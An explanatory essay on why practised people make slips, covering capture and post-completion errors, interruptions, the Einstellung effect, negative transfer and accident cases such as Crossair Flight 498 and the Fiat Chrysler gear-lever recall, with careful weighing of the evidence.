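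The theory also has to explain why the wrong chunk starts. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013), Dezfouli and Balleine argue that the goal-directed system first selects a goal and then a habit that will achieve it. On that view, James's diner may have started an undressing routine to change for dinner and continued past the point where he should have stopped. He would not have needed to select the goal of going to bed. Botvinick and Plaut's network can produce a similar error without separate chunks, by confusing two routines during the steps they share.

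A person could also make a capture error while planning. If the driver has forgotten the fish, going straight home has the highest predicted value, so model-based control selects it. The choice is still fully sensitive to the outcomes the driver is considering, which don't include the fish. This explanation fits cases in which people forget what is different about the day, but not the case of the library visitor who took out a wallet at the turnstile while knowing that no money was required.

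## Why practised people slip

Norman's schemas, Botvinick and Plaut's network and Dezfouli and Balleine's chunks all imply that the practice that lets people carry out a routine without thinking also makes it more likely to run on the wrong occasion. Reason reached the same conclusion from his diaries and put it in the subtitle of *Actions not as planned* (1979), "the price of automatization". In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* he describes slips as the penalty for having automatic skills, but considers the benefits of how the mind works to far outweigh the errors.

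The claim that practised people are more prone to slips could mean that they are more likely than beginners to go wrong each time they act. It could also mean only that they perform many more routine actions and so make more slips in total. Suppose a beginner makes 10 cups of coffee in a month and spoils one, while a barista makes 2,000 and spoils 20. The barista has made twenty times as many errors, but at a tenth of the beginner's error rate. Or the claim could mean that practised people make a different kind of error, going wrong fluently and without noticing, while beginners hesitate and fumble.

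A capture error requires some practice by definition. Experiments are needed to determine whether further practice keeps increasing the risk, and the answer may depend on whether the task is the same as usual or one detail has changed.

### Changing one step of a practised sequence

In the Slip Induction Task, developed at the University of Waterloo, people learn a routine, and then part of it occasionally changes. Clark (2010), in *Oops! I can't believe I did that!!*, describes a version in which 33 students learned a fixed sequence of seven hand movements, each from a central button to one of four surrounding buttons. An arrow indicated each movement, and during practice it always appeared on the side it pointed to. Some students practised the sequence 20 times, others 120 or 360 times.

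All the students then performed it another 600 times. In 24 per cent of these trials one arrow was different, and the students knew to go wherever it pointed.

| Practice runs before the test | No change | Arrow in a new place, usual direction | Arrow in its usual place, new direction | Arrow in a new place, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.6% correct | 95.7% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| 120 | 99.7% correct | 99.2% | 20.9% | 57.0% |
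| 360 | 99.6% correct | 97.4% | 19.5% | 52.8% |

Students who hardly ever got the normal sequence wrong missed most of the arrows that appeared in the usual place but pointed in a new direction. Habit was probably not the only reason, because people also tend to move towards the side where a signal appears. When an arrow stayed on the right but pointed up, its position also drew the hand towards the practised button. Students did much better when the arrow also appeared in a new place, where its position no longer favoured that button.

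Accuracy on arrows with a new direction was lower after more practice, but the effect was not statistically significant. With an average of only 11 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The groups also became more alike during the test, because everyone performed the normal sequence 456 more times. Students who had started with 20 practice runs soon had as much experience as the others had at the start.

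Practice may cause slips by making people faster. In their last practice runs, the students with 360 repetitions completed the sequence in about 4.1 seconds, while those with 20 took 6.6 seconds. Across the whole group, faster students made more errors on the altered trials. They also tended to leave the central button slightly sooner on the movements they got wrong, which suggests they sometimes started moving before taking in the new arrow.

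The best evidence that practice can raise the error rate comes from mental arithmetic. Woltz's *Errors in Skilled Performance* reports experiments from 1993 in which people reduced a string of digits to a single digit by applying rules from left to right. In the simplest version, two identical digits became one of that digit, and two different digits became the missing member of the set 1, 2 and 3. The string 113 therefore becomes 13 and then 2. Among 667 US Air Force recruits, those who had practised longest made more errors when a problem needed the rules in an unfamiliar order. The error rate itself rose, not just the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

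A harder version used four-digit strings and four rules. For example, 9687 and 9688 need the same two rules at the start and different rules at the end. One group of students solved 1,320 problems before the unfamiliar rule sequences appeared, and another solved 360. All the students could press the space bar to retake any problem they thought they had got wrong, so Woltz could tell which errors they had not noticed.

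The highly practised students made unnoticed errors on about 10 per cent of the unfamiliar sequences. The rate was between 4 and 6 per cent for the less practised students on those sequences and for both groups on familiar ones. The highly practised students gave wrong answers as quickly as correct ones, whereas the less practised students were much slower when they were wrong. This is close to what Reason's theory predicts, which is that a strong routine runs to its end because the problem began in the usual way.

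A follow-up with 49 highly practised students makes it less certain that these errors come from starting a familiar sequence. Some of the unfamiliar problems began with two practised rules and others did not. If a familiar start caused the errors, students should have made more of them on the first kind, but they made about as many on both. Woltz instead cites speed as evidence for the explanation, since students answered quickly when they got the problems with a familiar start wrong.

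Two other results from the same project do not fit the usual account of absent-mindedness. Solving up to three problems in a row with one sequence of rules did not make people misapply it to the next problem, although Reason thought that recently used routines intrude more easily. A second task that occupied working memory made moderately skilled people miss more of their errors, as expected, but highly skilled people missed fewer. Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) later concluded that people make such errors mainly because they have difficulty turning their attention away from familiar operations.

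### Coffee and house keys

Experiments with more everyday tasks give less support to the idea that practice raises the error rate. In the interrupted coffee-making experiment that tested Botvinick and Plaut's network, 22 students made 50 cups in a session, and four returned for a second session. The experimenter interrupted about four cups in five with a subtraction problem. Students then started the wrong part of the task, for example by adding sugar twice, on 4.0 per cent of the cups interrupted in the middle of a subtask and 0.9 per cent of those interrupted at its end. They made no such errors on uninterrupted cups.

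Students made 17 of their 23 errors in the first half of the session, so they slipped less as they gained practice. But they had to vary the order of cream and sugar, which would have kept them from settling into a single routine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about interruptions than about strong habits.

*Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* describes a longer test with people's own front-door keys. Participants put a coloured cover on their house key and carried a similar dummy key with a cover of another colour. After three or six weeks they swapped the covers, so the familiar colour was on the key that did not fit. They filled in a short form each time they came home for four days at the start of learning, four days at the end of it and four days after the swap. They scored their first action from 0 (taking the right key) to 3 (putting the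 dummy in the lock).

The main analysis covered 38 people. By the end of the learning period they were paying less attention to the keys. After the swap they made more mistakes, took longer and found it harder to choose the right key. This is good evidence that a few weeks of ordinary use can create a small habit that gets in the way later. But only effort rose above its level in the first days with the covers. People did not make significantly more mistakes than in those first days, so they had mostly just lost the accuracy they had gained through practice.

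Six weeks of practice caused no more trouble after the swap than three. The researchers took this to mean that three weeks was enough to form a strong habit. But participants recorded little more than one entry a day, so six weeks amounted to only 50 or 60 uses, far fewer than most people make of a house key before they move. The participants who had the most trouble after the swap were not those who made the most errors on a laboratory slips-of-action test, which makes it harder to argue that some people are more prone to habit than others.

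Comparing age groups gives a rough test of the effect of much longer practice. Older people have followed many of their routines for decades, yet Clark notes that they reported fewer slips than younger people in Jónsdóttir and colleagues' diary study. James Reason suggests that older people rely more on lists and other reminders. In the Slip Induction Task, where lists are no help, older adults also made fewer slips, but they worked more slowly.

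### When a known solution hides a better one

Practice can also affect which plan a person chooses. In the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps the person from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes the classic demonstration, which Abraham Luchins published in 1942. People had to measure out an amount of water with three jugs, and the same long method solved each of the first five problems. The next two could be solved by either that method or a shortcut. For example, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 litres, one can get 20 litres by filling the largest jug and pouring off 23 litres once and 3 litres twice, but it is much easier to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3.

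After solving five problems by a long method, more than 80 per cent of the participants missed a shortcut. When they were then given a problem that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed it, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not seen the first five problems. Five repetitions were enough to make participants overlook an easy method, though too few to make them experts.

Chess allows a better test because players have years of practice. Pertti Saariluoma gave six players positions that contained both a familiar way to win and a better, less familiar one. The better one made up only 11 per cent of their solutions. Six other players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and the better one made up 69 per cent of their solutions. Players of this strength could find the better solution but usually did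 not when a familiar one was available.

In 2008, Bilalić and colleagues found that the presence of a familiar solution reduced expert chess players' performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less it affected them, which suggests that skill doesn't make people steadily more rigid.

Eye movements suggest why people stick with a familiar idea. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010) reports that chess players who said they were looking for alternatives kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for their first idea. They were trying to check their plan but mostly examined evidence in its favour.

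Toner, Montero and Moran class the chess errors as planning mistakes, not slips, in *The perils of automaticity* (2015). The Einstellung effect shows that familiar knowledge can stop someone from finding an alternative, but it cannot show that experts are worse at carrying out an alternative they have already chosen.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots follow detailed written procedures, so it is usually clear what they should have done. In the 2007 chapter *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, NASA researcher Dismukes counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error was a cause or a contributing factor. In five of them, omitting a normal step played a central part. Two crews took off without setting the flaps and slats, which give the wings enough lift at low speed, and one of them crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988. The other three failed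 to turn up the hydraulic pumps that lower the landing gear, switch on the heater for the speed sensors, or arm the wing panels that help the aircraft stop. The pilots were highly experienced and had performed these steps correctly on thousands of flights.

Dismukes and colleagues also examined a fifth of the reports airline pilots sent to a voluntary safety scheme over 12 months. They clearly identified a memory failure in 75 reports. In 74 of these, the pilot had failed to do something they intended to, and only one involved forgotten information.

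Dismukes gives two main reasons why an experienced pilot might leave out or replace a familiar step. One is that the usual cue is missing. At a given airline, for example, the captain may always call for the flaps after the checklist that follows engine start and before taxiing. If there is slush on the taxiway, the crew may wait until the end of the taxi to set the flaps, so that slush does not freeze on them. By then the crew have passed the points that normally prompt the call, which are the checklist and the view of the parking area. They now have to remember a step that usually comes to mind by itself, and they may not realise how much easier it has become to forget.

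One airline captain landed his own small aircraft with the wheels up, which was a lapse rather than a capture error. He was used to lowering the wheels when the runway passed under the wing as he flew alongside it. This time he flew straight in, so he never got that cue.

The other reason is that people can take the usual step out of habit when a one-off change is needed. Dismukes imagines an airport where crews almost always turn left to a heading of 300 degrees on reaching 2,000 feet. One day the controller tells a crew to turn to 330 instead. When they reach 2,000 feet they are busy, and everything around them is strongly associated with 300, so they may set 300 without noticing. To avoid this, they have to remember the new heading and also keep themselves from setting the old one. The slip is a capture error, like Norman's drive to the fish store.

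Interruptions may also cause more trouble for experienced people. Dismukes speculates that a pilot who has prepared the same cockpit thousands of times, perhaps earlier the same day, may mistake a memory of finishing a step on another flight for a memory of finishing it on this one. People without years of practice also forget to resume interrupted tasks. In an experiment by his group, participants answered blocks of test questions and had to return to any block the computer interrupted. They remembered to do so only 48 per cent of the time. A four-second blank screen at the start of the interruption raised this to 65 per cent.

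### The errors that remain

Like the diary counts, the two sets of airline figures do not give a rate of errors per opportunity or compare experienced pilots with beginners. Researchers from the group watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit and could have counted opportunities for error, but they saw too few errors to analyse.

The 74 reports may also be skewed towards errors that could get pilots into trouble, because pilots submit them partly for protection from prosecution. Missing a required step is more likely to get a pilot into trouble than briefly forgetting a fact. Dismukes acknowledges this and concludes only that failures to carry out an intention are more frequent, more serious or easier to remember than failures to recall information.

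Even if the reports were a fair sample, such a lopsided result would not mean that experience makes pilots forget more steps. Suppose a trainee makes 50 errors from not remembering how to do something and 50 from not remembering to do it. If experience removes 99 per cent of the first group and half of the second, 0.5 errors remain in the first and 25 in the second. Forgotten intentions then make up 98 per cent of the remaining errors, close to the proportion in the pilots' reports, even though the trainee has improved at both. Dismukes also suggests that experience protects pilots well against forgetting information but less well against forgetting to act.

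The best-supported claim is therefore that skill changes the kind of error people make. Woltz's highly practised students gave fast wrong answers without noticing, and the pilots left out steps they knew well. The claim that experts slip more because they perform more routine actions is probably true of many everyday slips, since each repetition is another chance to get it wrong. But nobody has made the counts that would confirm it.

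Experts do not, as a general rule, slip more often per action than novices. They may do so when a familiar task needs an unfamiliar step, although Woltz's experiments are the only good evidence for this, and the chess results suggest the opposite. Even if they do, practice can still reduce errors overall. Suppose it lowers a person's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent when the task is unchanged, but raises it from 5 per cent to 10 per cent when one step has changed. The practised person will make fewer errors overall as long as fewer than four occasions in nine involve a change. Few routines change that often, but the remaining errors will be concentrated on the occasions when something is different.

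## Forgetting the last step after the goal is reached

People also leave out familiar steps when nothing has changed. Someone takes cash from a bank machine and walks away without the card, or collects a stack of photocopies and leaves the original on the glass. Psychologists call this a post-completion error because the person achieves the main goal of the task and then omits a remaining step.

The airline crews who took off without setting the flaps also forgot a routine step, but they still needed the flaps for the takeoff. Someone who leaves their card in a bank machine already has the money they came for, and nothing else in the errand depends on the card.

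People who make this error usually know the step. In *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) excluded two volunteers who left out the final step every time, because they might never have learned it. The other 31 volunteers omitted it on 16 per cent of trials and remembered it on the rest. In Reason's terms this is a lapse, but Li and colleagues follow Norman's broader usage and call it a slip.

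### Losing the support of the main goal

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, proposed that people make the error when they have too much else in mind. Their volunteers played a computer game in which they had to switch on a tracker before firing at an enemy ship and switch it off after destroying the ship. Leaving the tracker on was a post-completion error.

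Some of the volunteers also had to remember letters while they played. Li and colleagues report that people with a large working-memory capacity and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for people with a small capacity and letters to remember. People with a large capacity and letters to remember did not differ significantly from people with a small capacity and no letters.

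Byrne and Bovair had predicted from a computer model that memory load would make players more likely to forget the last step. In the model, the main goal of destroying the ship sends activation to its actions, including switching off the tracker. Once the ship is destroyed, the goal is satisfied and stops sending activation. Total activation is limited, so if the player is also holding letters in memory, too little may be left to keep the last step available until the player can carry it out.

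This explains why someone can remember every earlier step and still forget the last one. It explains errors under light load less well, because the model should not make them. People with spare capacity still forgot the tracker fairly often, and in another of Byrne and Bovair's experiments, without any letters, volunteers made the error on 13 of 140 occasions. The last step may also have been harder to remember because players had less practice at it. They repeated the firing steps until they hit the ship but switched off the tracker only once.

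### Decay and the need for a cue

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, accept that the main goal can remind a person of the remaining steps, but they dispute Byrne and Bovair's model of forgetting, in which a finished goal loses its activation only when something else takes it up. They object that with too little else in mind, the finished goal would stay active and interfere, so people should make more errors as their memory load falls. Byrne and Bovair predicted and found the opposite. Both descriptions of the model could be right only if errors became more likely under very light loads, which would let the finished goal interfere, as well as under heavy loads, which would crowd out the last step.

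Altmann and Trafton's own model has no fixed total of activation. Each goal fades with time, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Without any reminder, a goal's activation is

activation = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is its age in seconds. The model allows about ten such retrievals a second, so someone who concentrates on a goal for a second and a half has retrieved it 15 times. Its activation is then ln(15 / √7), or about 1.73, when the goal is seven seconds old, and about 0.55 when it is 75 seconds old.

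Suppose the older goal is to take the original off the copier and the newer one is to answer a colleague's question. The person has given both the same attention, so the newer goal's activation is higher by about 1.2, and the person will usually recall that goal. For the person to recall the older goal instead, a reminder has to add at least that much to its activation. The reminder might be an object in view or the preceding step, if practice has linked the two steps in memory. Activation also varies randomly, so the person will sometimes recall the weaker goal anyway.

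On this account, people forget the last step by default and avoid doing so by learning a cue. Byrne and Bovair emphasise how much else the person has to remember, while Altmann and Trafton also treat the passage of time as important. Adding a quiet pause before the last step would help to distinguish the two accounts. If activation decays with time, the pause should cause errors even when the person has nothing else to remember.

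*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a later model that combines decay with activation spreading from one memory to another. The model reproduced the effects of memory load in Byrne and Bovair's game and of interruptions in a different task. One set of mechanisms can therefore produce both results, although fitting a model to known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

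### Interruptions just before the end

Li and colleagues used a simulated doughnut machine to test how much the preceding step matters. Volunteers filled in settings for five compartments in a fixed order, clicking a selector to activate each one. They then pressed a button to make the doughnuts and closed a report showing how many they had made. The last step was to clean the machine before turning to a second computer for the next order. On some trials, the screen switched without warning to 75 seconds of mental arithmetic, either just before the cleaning step or earlier in the task.

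In the first experiment, volunteers had to clean the machine after every order. The second experiment's analysis included 34 other people, who had to clean it after only a third of the orders. A message at the start told them when. The table gives the rates on trials that required cleaning, and how often people went on to the wrong part of the task at an earlier point.

| Timing of the interruption | Forgot to clean, experiment 1 | Went to wrong part, experiment 1 | Forgot to clean, experiment 2 | Went to wrong part, experiment 2 |
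|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% | 41.2% | 48.5% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 1.1% | 17.6% | 0% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 0.6% | 23.5% | 0.9% |

In the first experiment, an interruption just before cleaning more than tripled the error rate, while an earlier one made almost no difference. People interrupted earlier still had to close the report, which could remind them to clean, but those interrupted just before cleaning had already closed it.

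Byrne and Bovair's account could also explain this result, since arithmetic adds to the load on memory just as the satisfied goal stops helping people remember the last step. It explains the errors in the middle of the task less well, because the main goal was still unfinished and should have supported the remaining steps. Interruptions just before those middle steps were about as disruptive as interruptions before cleaning, which fits better with the idea that each step prompts the next.

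In Botvinick and Bylsma's coffee experiment, by contrast, interruptions at the end of a subtask did relatively little harm. The two results are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues did not interrupt people in the middle of a compartment. Their machine also erased each compartment's settings as soon as the person finished with it, so nothing on the screen showed how far they had got.

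Even on uninterrupted trials in the first experiment, people forgot the last step, cleaning the machine, 8.6 per cent of the time. They went to the wrong part of the task at only 0.6 per cent of the points where they could have done so. Lack of practice does not explain the difference, because everyone had to clean the machine after every order. Li and colleagues point to a "false completion signal": people saw a report that the doughnuts were ready, much as someone at a photocopier sees the copies in the tray and thinks the job is done. A signal was also already flashing to show that they could collect the next order.

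A step can be easy to forget even when it isn't the last one. In the same experiment, people failed to click the selector for the first compartment 115 times in 341 trials, more often than they forgot to clean. The machine required this click, but the click did not directly help make a doughnut. *Different Cognitive Mechanisms Account for Different Types of Procedural Steps* (Ament, Blandford and Cox, 2009) therefore treats post-completion errors as one example of a wider group of errors on steps that do not directly serve the main goal. But interruptions did not make people more likely to miss the later selector clicks, which suggests that these omissions have a different cause from forgetting to clean.

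### Reminders at the right moment

If people forget the last step because nothing brings it to mind, a reminder should help most if it appears when the step is due. Chung and Byrne tested this in 2008 with the tracker game. According to Li and colleagues, a changing visual cue that appeared just before players had to switch off the tracker eliminated the error. An unchanging cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

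Altmann and Trafton's model suggests why timing matters. Someone who sees a reminder too early still has to remember the step until the goal is reached, just as they would without the reminder. A cue at the right moment can activate the intention when it is needed, but it must also attract attention, because by then the person may be turning to the next task. A ticket machine that beeps as it returns the change can do both if the customer has learned what the beep means. Chung and Byrne's two cues differed both in when they appeared and in whether they changed, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

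Trying harder seems to help less than changing the task. In 2006 Byrne and Davis tested praise for good performance, criticism for poor performance, retraining and simple practice. Errors fell across sessions in every group, but Li and colleagues report that the motivational measures did not reliably reduce errors beyond the effect of practice. In another version of the game, players had to carry out the troublesome step before they could complete the task, and the error disappeared.

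### A wire left in a vein

A similar omission can happen when a doctor inserts a central venous catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. The doctor puts a thin guidewire into the vein, slides the catheter over it and pulls out the wire. PSNet's *Surprise Wire* describes an emergency physician who placed a catheter in a patient's femoral vein, in the groin, and left the wire inside. A nurse in intensive care had some difficulty using the catheter but could draw blood through it. About a week later, a nurse removed the catheter and found the wire. The patient was unharmed.

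*Retained Guidewire Following Bedside Femoral Venous Catheterization*, a report of another case, puts the rate of retained guidewires at about 0.03 per cent of insertions. It attributes such incidents more often to failing to complete the procedure than to difficulty reaching the vein, and lists interruption and distraction among the possible causes. This fits the laboratory results, although the *Surprise Wire* account does not show what the physician was thinking about.

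*Preventing Retained Central Venous Catheter Guidewires* notes that after removing the wire, the clinician still has to stitch the catheter in place and apply a dressing. Forgetting the wire therefore counts as a post-completion error only if the main goal is to get the catheter into the vein. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about how doctors think of the task.

Patients may not feel a wire left inside them, so this omission can go unnoticed much longer than a forgotten bank card. *Percutaneous extraction of retained guidewire from a 22-year-old woman* cites 73 cases reported to the Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals. Up to 40 per cent were discovered only after the patient had gone home, and four patients died.

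One hospital had two cases and introduced compulsory training for its junior doctors. Infection Control Today reports that a third case followed two years later. The hospital then added a pop-up reminder to its electronic records, but a fourth case occurred the next year. These repeat cases resemble the weak effects of retraining and badly timed cues in the tracker game. But they are poor evidence that the measures did nothing, because such rare events could still happen occasionally even if the risk had halved.

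### Is another routine taking over?

The sequence that customers have practised most at a bank machine normally includes taking the card, so a customer who followed it to the end would leave with both the card and the cash. Habit should therefore protect against forgetting the card, as Altmann and Trafton suggest when they say that practice turns each step into a cue for the next.

The doughnut experiments offer some support for this. Without interruptions, people forgot to clean the machine on 8.6 per cent of trials when they always had to do it and on 23.5 per cent when they had to do it only sometimes. The second group had less practice at cleaning, but also had to remember whether the current order required it. They were carrying out a delayed intention, like a driver who has to remember to buy fish. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends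 the goal-memory model to show how something a person sees can bring back such an intention.

The second group also made the opposite error, cleaning the machine 45 times in the 408 trials that did not require it. An extra cleaning slightly resembles a capture error, since closing the report may have prompted the next step regardless of the instruction. But fewer trials ended with cleaning than without it, so the usual explanation that the stronger habit wins does not fit.

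The next activity competes with the unfinished step. People in the doughnut task had a new order waiting, and a customer with cash in hand may already be thinking about the shops. The next activity need not be a strong habit, because any new goal could displace the unfinished step once the old intention has lost its support. An experimenter could test whether the next activity matters at all by removing the follow-on task and seeing whether people still forget.

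A fading intention therefore explains most post-completion errors better than capture does. An exception would be someone who is used to a cash machine that returns the card before the cash and then uses one that returns it afterwards. They might take the money and leave without the card because taking the money is normally their last step.

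## Accidents after equipment or conditions change

Negative transfer occurs when something learned on one device makes a person worse at using another. For example, a customer whose usual bank machine returns the card before the cash may leave the card behind at a machine that gives the cash first. Earlier practice usually helps, so someone who can drive one car can drive most others. Practice does the most harm when a new device presents an old cue but needs a different response, because the cue still prompts the old one.

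The classic evidence comes from experiments with lists of word pairs. Volunteers first learn to say "candle" when they see "river", and later learn to say "table" to the same word. They usually learn the second list more slowly than people whose first list used unrelated cue words, and they sometimes give the old answer. In 1949 the American psychologist Charles Osgood concluded from such experiments that interference is greatest when the cue stays the same and the new response is the opposite of the old one. By that rule, swapping a car's brake and accelerator would be more dangerous than replacing both with a hand lever.

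Learning the new response does not erase the old one. In response remapping experiments, people who gave the new response correctly when they had time often returned to the old one when they had to hurry. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that fatigue, fear, heat and noise are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an error but make one more likely. An operator might therefore use a changed machine correctly for months and then make the old movement in an emergency.

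People who switch between devices can have trouble with both. Raissi, Dimara and colleagues interviewed people about this for *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*. Interviewees most often reported that learning a new interface had made them worse at entering text on an old one. In an experiment with two keyboard layouts, even small changes in the new layout reduced performance across the whole old one.

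### A factory accident and an experiment

In *Interface changes causing accidents*, Besnard and Cacitti (2005) started with a factory accident on a machine with altered controls and tested the same kind of change in an experiment. They argue that experts reuse old actions on a new device to save mental effort and accept an imperfect fit between the old procedure and the new problem. On this view, a change is most dangerous when operators can still work much as before, because nothing forces them to stop and learn the new controls.

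Pairing an accident with an experiment is useful because an investigator has only one case and cannot rerun it with an operator who has different experience. An experimenter can train many people on one layout, change only the controls and count the errors. Those errors can show that such a change could have caused the accident, but to determine whether it did, the investigator needs facts about the accident itself, such as which control the operator used and whether the intended control had been in that position on the older machines.

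A new layout can also cause errors because it is confusing. The best way to check is to test people who have never used the old layout. If they make the same errors just as often, the new controls are probably the cause, rather than habit.

### A double-decker on a single-decker route

The Welsh bus driver who drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge in 1982 was on his usual road, and only the height of the vehicle had changed. The upper deck is above and behind the driver, so he would have seen little ahead of him to remind him of the extra height.

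Habit would explain why an experienced driver took that road and approached the bridge without alarm, since he had passed under it safely many times. His statement at the inquest, if accurate, also counts against the simplest alternative, that he remembered the upper deck but misjudged the height of the bridge, which would have been a mistake and not a capture error. But Reason gives no findings about the warning signs, or about who assigned the double-decker and what they told the driver. Poor signs or a missing instruction could have contributed even if habit did too.

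Other buses have hit low bridges for reasons that may not involve habit. The Independent reported on a double-decker that crashed on a route for single-deckers in Cheshire. A county council spokesman said the driver had "almost certainly" ignored the restriction, and had also driven through a no-right-turn sign and missed a low-bridge sign. *Husband And Lawyers Issue Road Safety Warning After Driver Jailed*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, describes a later crash in Swansea, where a double-decker hit a railway bridge when the driver took a detour. Driving his usual route out of habit would presumably have kept the passengers safe.

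### Crossair Flight 498

Crossair Flight 498 crashed near Zurich on January 10, 2000, killing all ten people on board. The commander had learned to fly in the Soviet Union, where the attitude display, which shows how an aircraft is tilting, used the opposite convention from the western one. On the Soviet display, an aircraft symbol tilts in front of a level horizon, while on the western display the symbol stays still and the horizon tilts, as the real horizon appears to do through the window.

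When an aircraft banks to the right, the horizon line on a Western display slopes down to the left. A pilot who read that line as if it were the Soviet aircraft symbol would think the aircraft was banking left. To level the wings, the pilot would roll right and make the bank steeper.

The Swiss *Final Report of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau* (2004) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The crew took off in darkness and soon entered low cloud. A controller told them to turn left towards a navigation beacon. The first officer entered the beacon in the navigation computer without specifying a left turn, and the computer selected the shorter turn, to the right. The commander was flying by hand and apparently followed the computer's guidance.

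| Seconds before impact | Bank angle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Left turn beginning | The controller told the crew to turn left |
| 40 | About 16° left | The aircraft began rolling to the right |
| 27 | 31° right | The commander gave a routine order to set climb power |
| 24 to 17 | 39–42° right | The commander held the bank roughly steady |
| 17 to 8 | 42° rising to 80° right | The controls moved erratically left and right, but mostly right |
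| Last 7 | Up to 137° right | The aircraft was in a spiral dive |

The investigators concluded that the commander had lost his spatial orientation, "with a probability bordering on certainty". They also listed as causes the incomplete computer entry, the crew's poor response to the changed instruction, the commander's decision not to use the autopilot and the first officer's weak attempts to intervene. They were more cautious about the old display, listing the commander's previously learned reaction pattern only among the factors that "may have contributed".

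Russian authorities gave them two pieces of evidence for such a pattern. By spring 2000, the Russians knew of 18 spiral dives since Soviet manufacturers had begun to adopt the western display in the late 1960s. In 15 of these, crews trained on the old display were flying with the western one, and all 15 ended in accidents. In the other three, the aircraft had the old display and the crews recovered. The Russians had also tested how quickly pilots trained on the old display could read an aircraft's attitude. After one second, 98 per cent could read it on the old display, but only 32 per cent of the same pilots could on the western one.

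Both results are consistent with negative transfer, but neither rules out other explanations. The count of dives does not include the number of flights made with each display. The reading test compared the same pilots on two instruments, so the Soviet display may be easier for anyone to read. Testing pilots trained only on the western display would settle this. If they also read the Soviet display faster, design would explain at least part of the difference, but if they read the western display faster, training would be the better explanation.

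The commander had already flown the Saab 340, with its western display, for 1,870 hours. Before that he had flown 6,582 hours, but 4,068 of them were in crop-dusting, where he flew by looking outside. That leaves about 2,500 hours in which he might have relied regularly on the Soviet display. He had therefore not practised the old habit far more than the new one, although he had learned it first and had never practised recovering from an unusual attitude. His conversion to the Saab took four months and did not cover the differences between eastern and western instruments. Aeroflot, the Russian airline, generally took more than twelve months to convert its pilots to western aircraft.

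The old display can also explain only part of the accident, because the bank had already passed 40 degrees before the erratic movements that the investigators connect with the commander's earlier training. He may have expected a left turn simply because he had heard the controller's instruction and the first officer's reply, and a course needle had just swung to the left. If he mistook the right turn for a left one, he could have corrected it in the wrong direction even if he had never seen a Soviet display.

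A sedative may also have slowed him. Toxicologists found a low concentration of phenazepam, a Russian tranquillizer, in his muscle tissue and could neither prove nor rule out a slight effect. The western display is hard to read at extreme angles, and the forces on the aircraft were too weak for the crew to feel that something was wrong. The first officer, who had not trained on Russian instruments, noticed the wrong direction of turn but probably did not recognize the dangerous bank until it was too late. He was busy setting the engines, so his delay does not show that the display would have misled him too.

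AINonline's *Avionics confusion had hand in Crossair Saab 340 accident* (2007) reports that appeals delayed the final report. The best-known objection came from Moritz Suter, Crossair's chief executive at the time of the crash. Apart from that dispute, the flight recorders could show how the controls moved but not how the commander read his display.

### A gear lever that sprang back

In 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled 811,586 vehicles because drivers were getting out without having put them in Park. The gear lever looked conventional but sprang back to the centre after each movement, so drivers could no longer tell the gear from its position and had to read an illuminated letter on the knob or the dashboard. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began its engineering analysis, its *ODI Resume* (2016) counted 306 cases in which a Jeep Grand Cherokee rolled away after the driver had meant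 to select Park. A second *ODI Resume* (2016), issued when NHTSA closed the case, reports 266 known crashes and 68 known injuries across the recalled models.

The regulator's tests showed that the lever was "not intuitive" and gave drivers poor visual and tactile feedback. Field data indicated that drivers failed to select Park more often with this lever, and that more vehicles rolled away. Some drivers told investigators they had believed the car was in Park and left it idling. Others thought they had switched the engine off. The stop button would not turn off the engine unless the car was in Park. This was meant to remind drivers to select Park, but many did not notice the quiet engine still running.

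FCA US (2018), the company's American arm, blamed "the driver's decision to exit the vehicle" with the engine running and without checking for Park. It added that neither the company nor the regulator had found a mechanical or electronic defect in the lever. But "decision" poorly describes what drivers did when they believed they had already selected Park. They were mistaken about the car's current state. The lever may have had no such defect, but a lever that works as designed can still encourage this mistake.

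Out of habit, drivers may have made the movement that selected Park in their previous car, and may not have looked at the display because they had never needed to. Poor feedback could cause much the same behaviour, because even someone who had never driven another car could let go of the lever too early and not notice. Some drivers may have made the right movement too soon, since the car could shift to Neutral if they tried to select Park above about 1.2 miles per hour.

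A fall in accidents after the later design changes would not show which of these causes had mattered more. Fiat Chrysler's new software put the car into Park automatically in the situations that had led to accidents, which would help whatever had caused the error. Later models had a lever that stayed in the selected position, which restored both the familiar movement and the feedback.

### How to tell whether an old routine was responsible

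Investigators start with the outcome and look backwards for an explanation, and experienced people have so many routines that one will usually resemble what went wrong. Reason writes that strong habit intrusions have been implicated in train crashes at Ludlow in 1956 and Lewisham in 1957, and in the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977, but he does not set out the evidence. These explanations may be right, but they would sound plausible even if they were wrong, because railway and airline crews do almost everything by routine.

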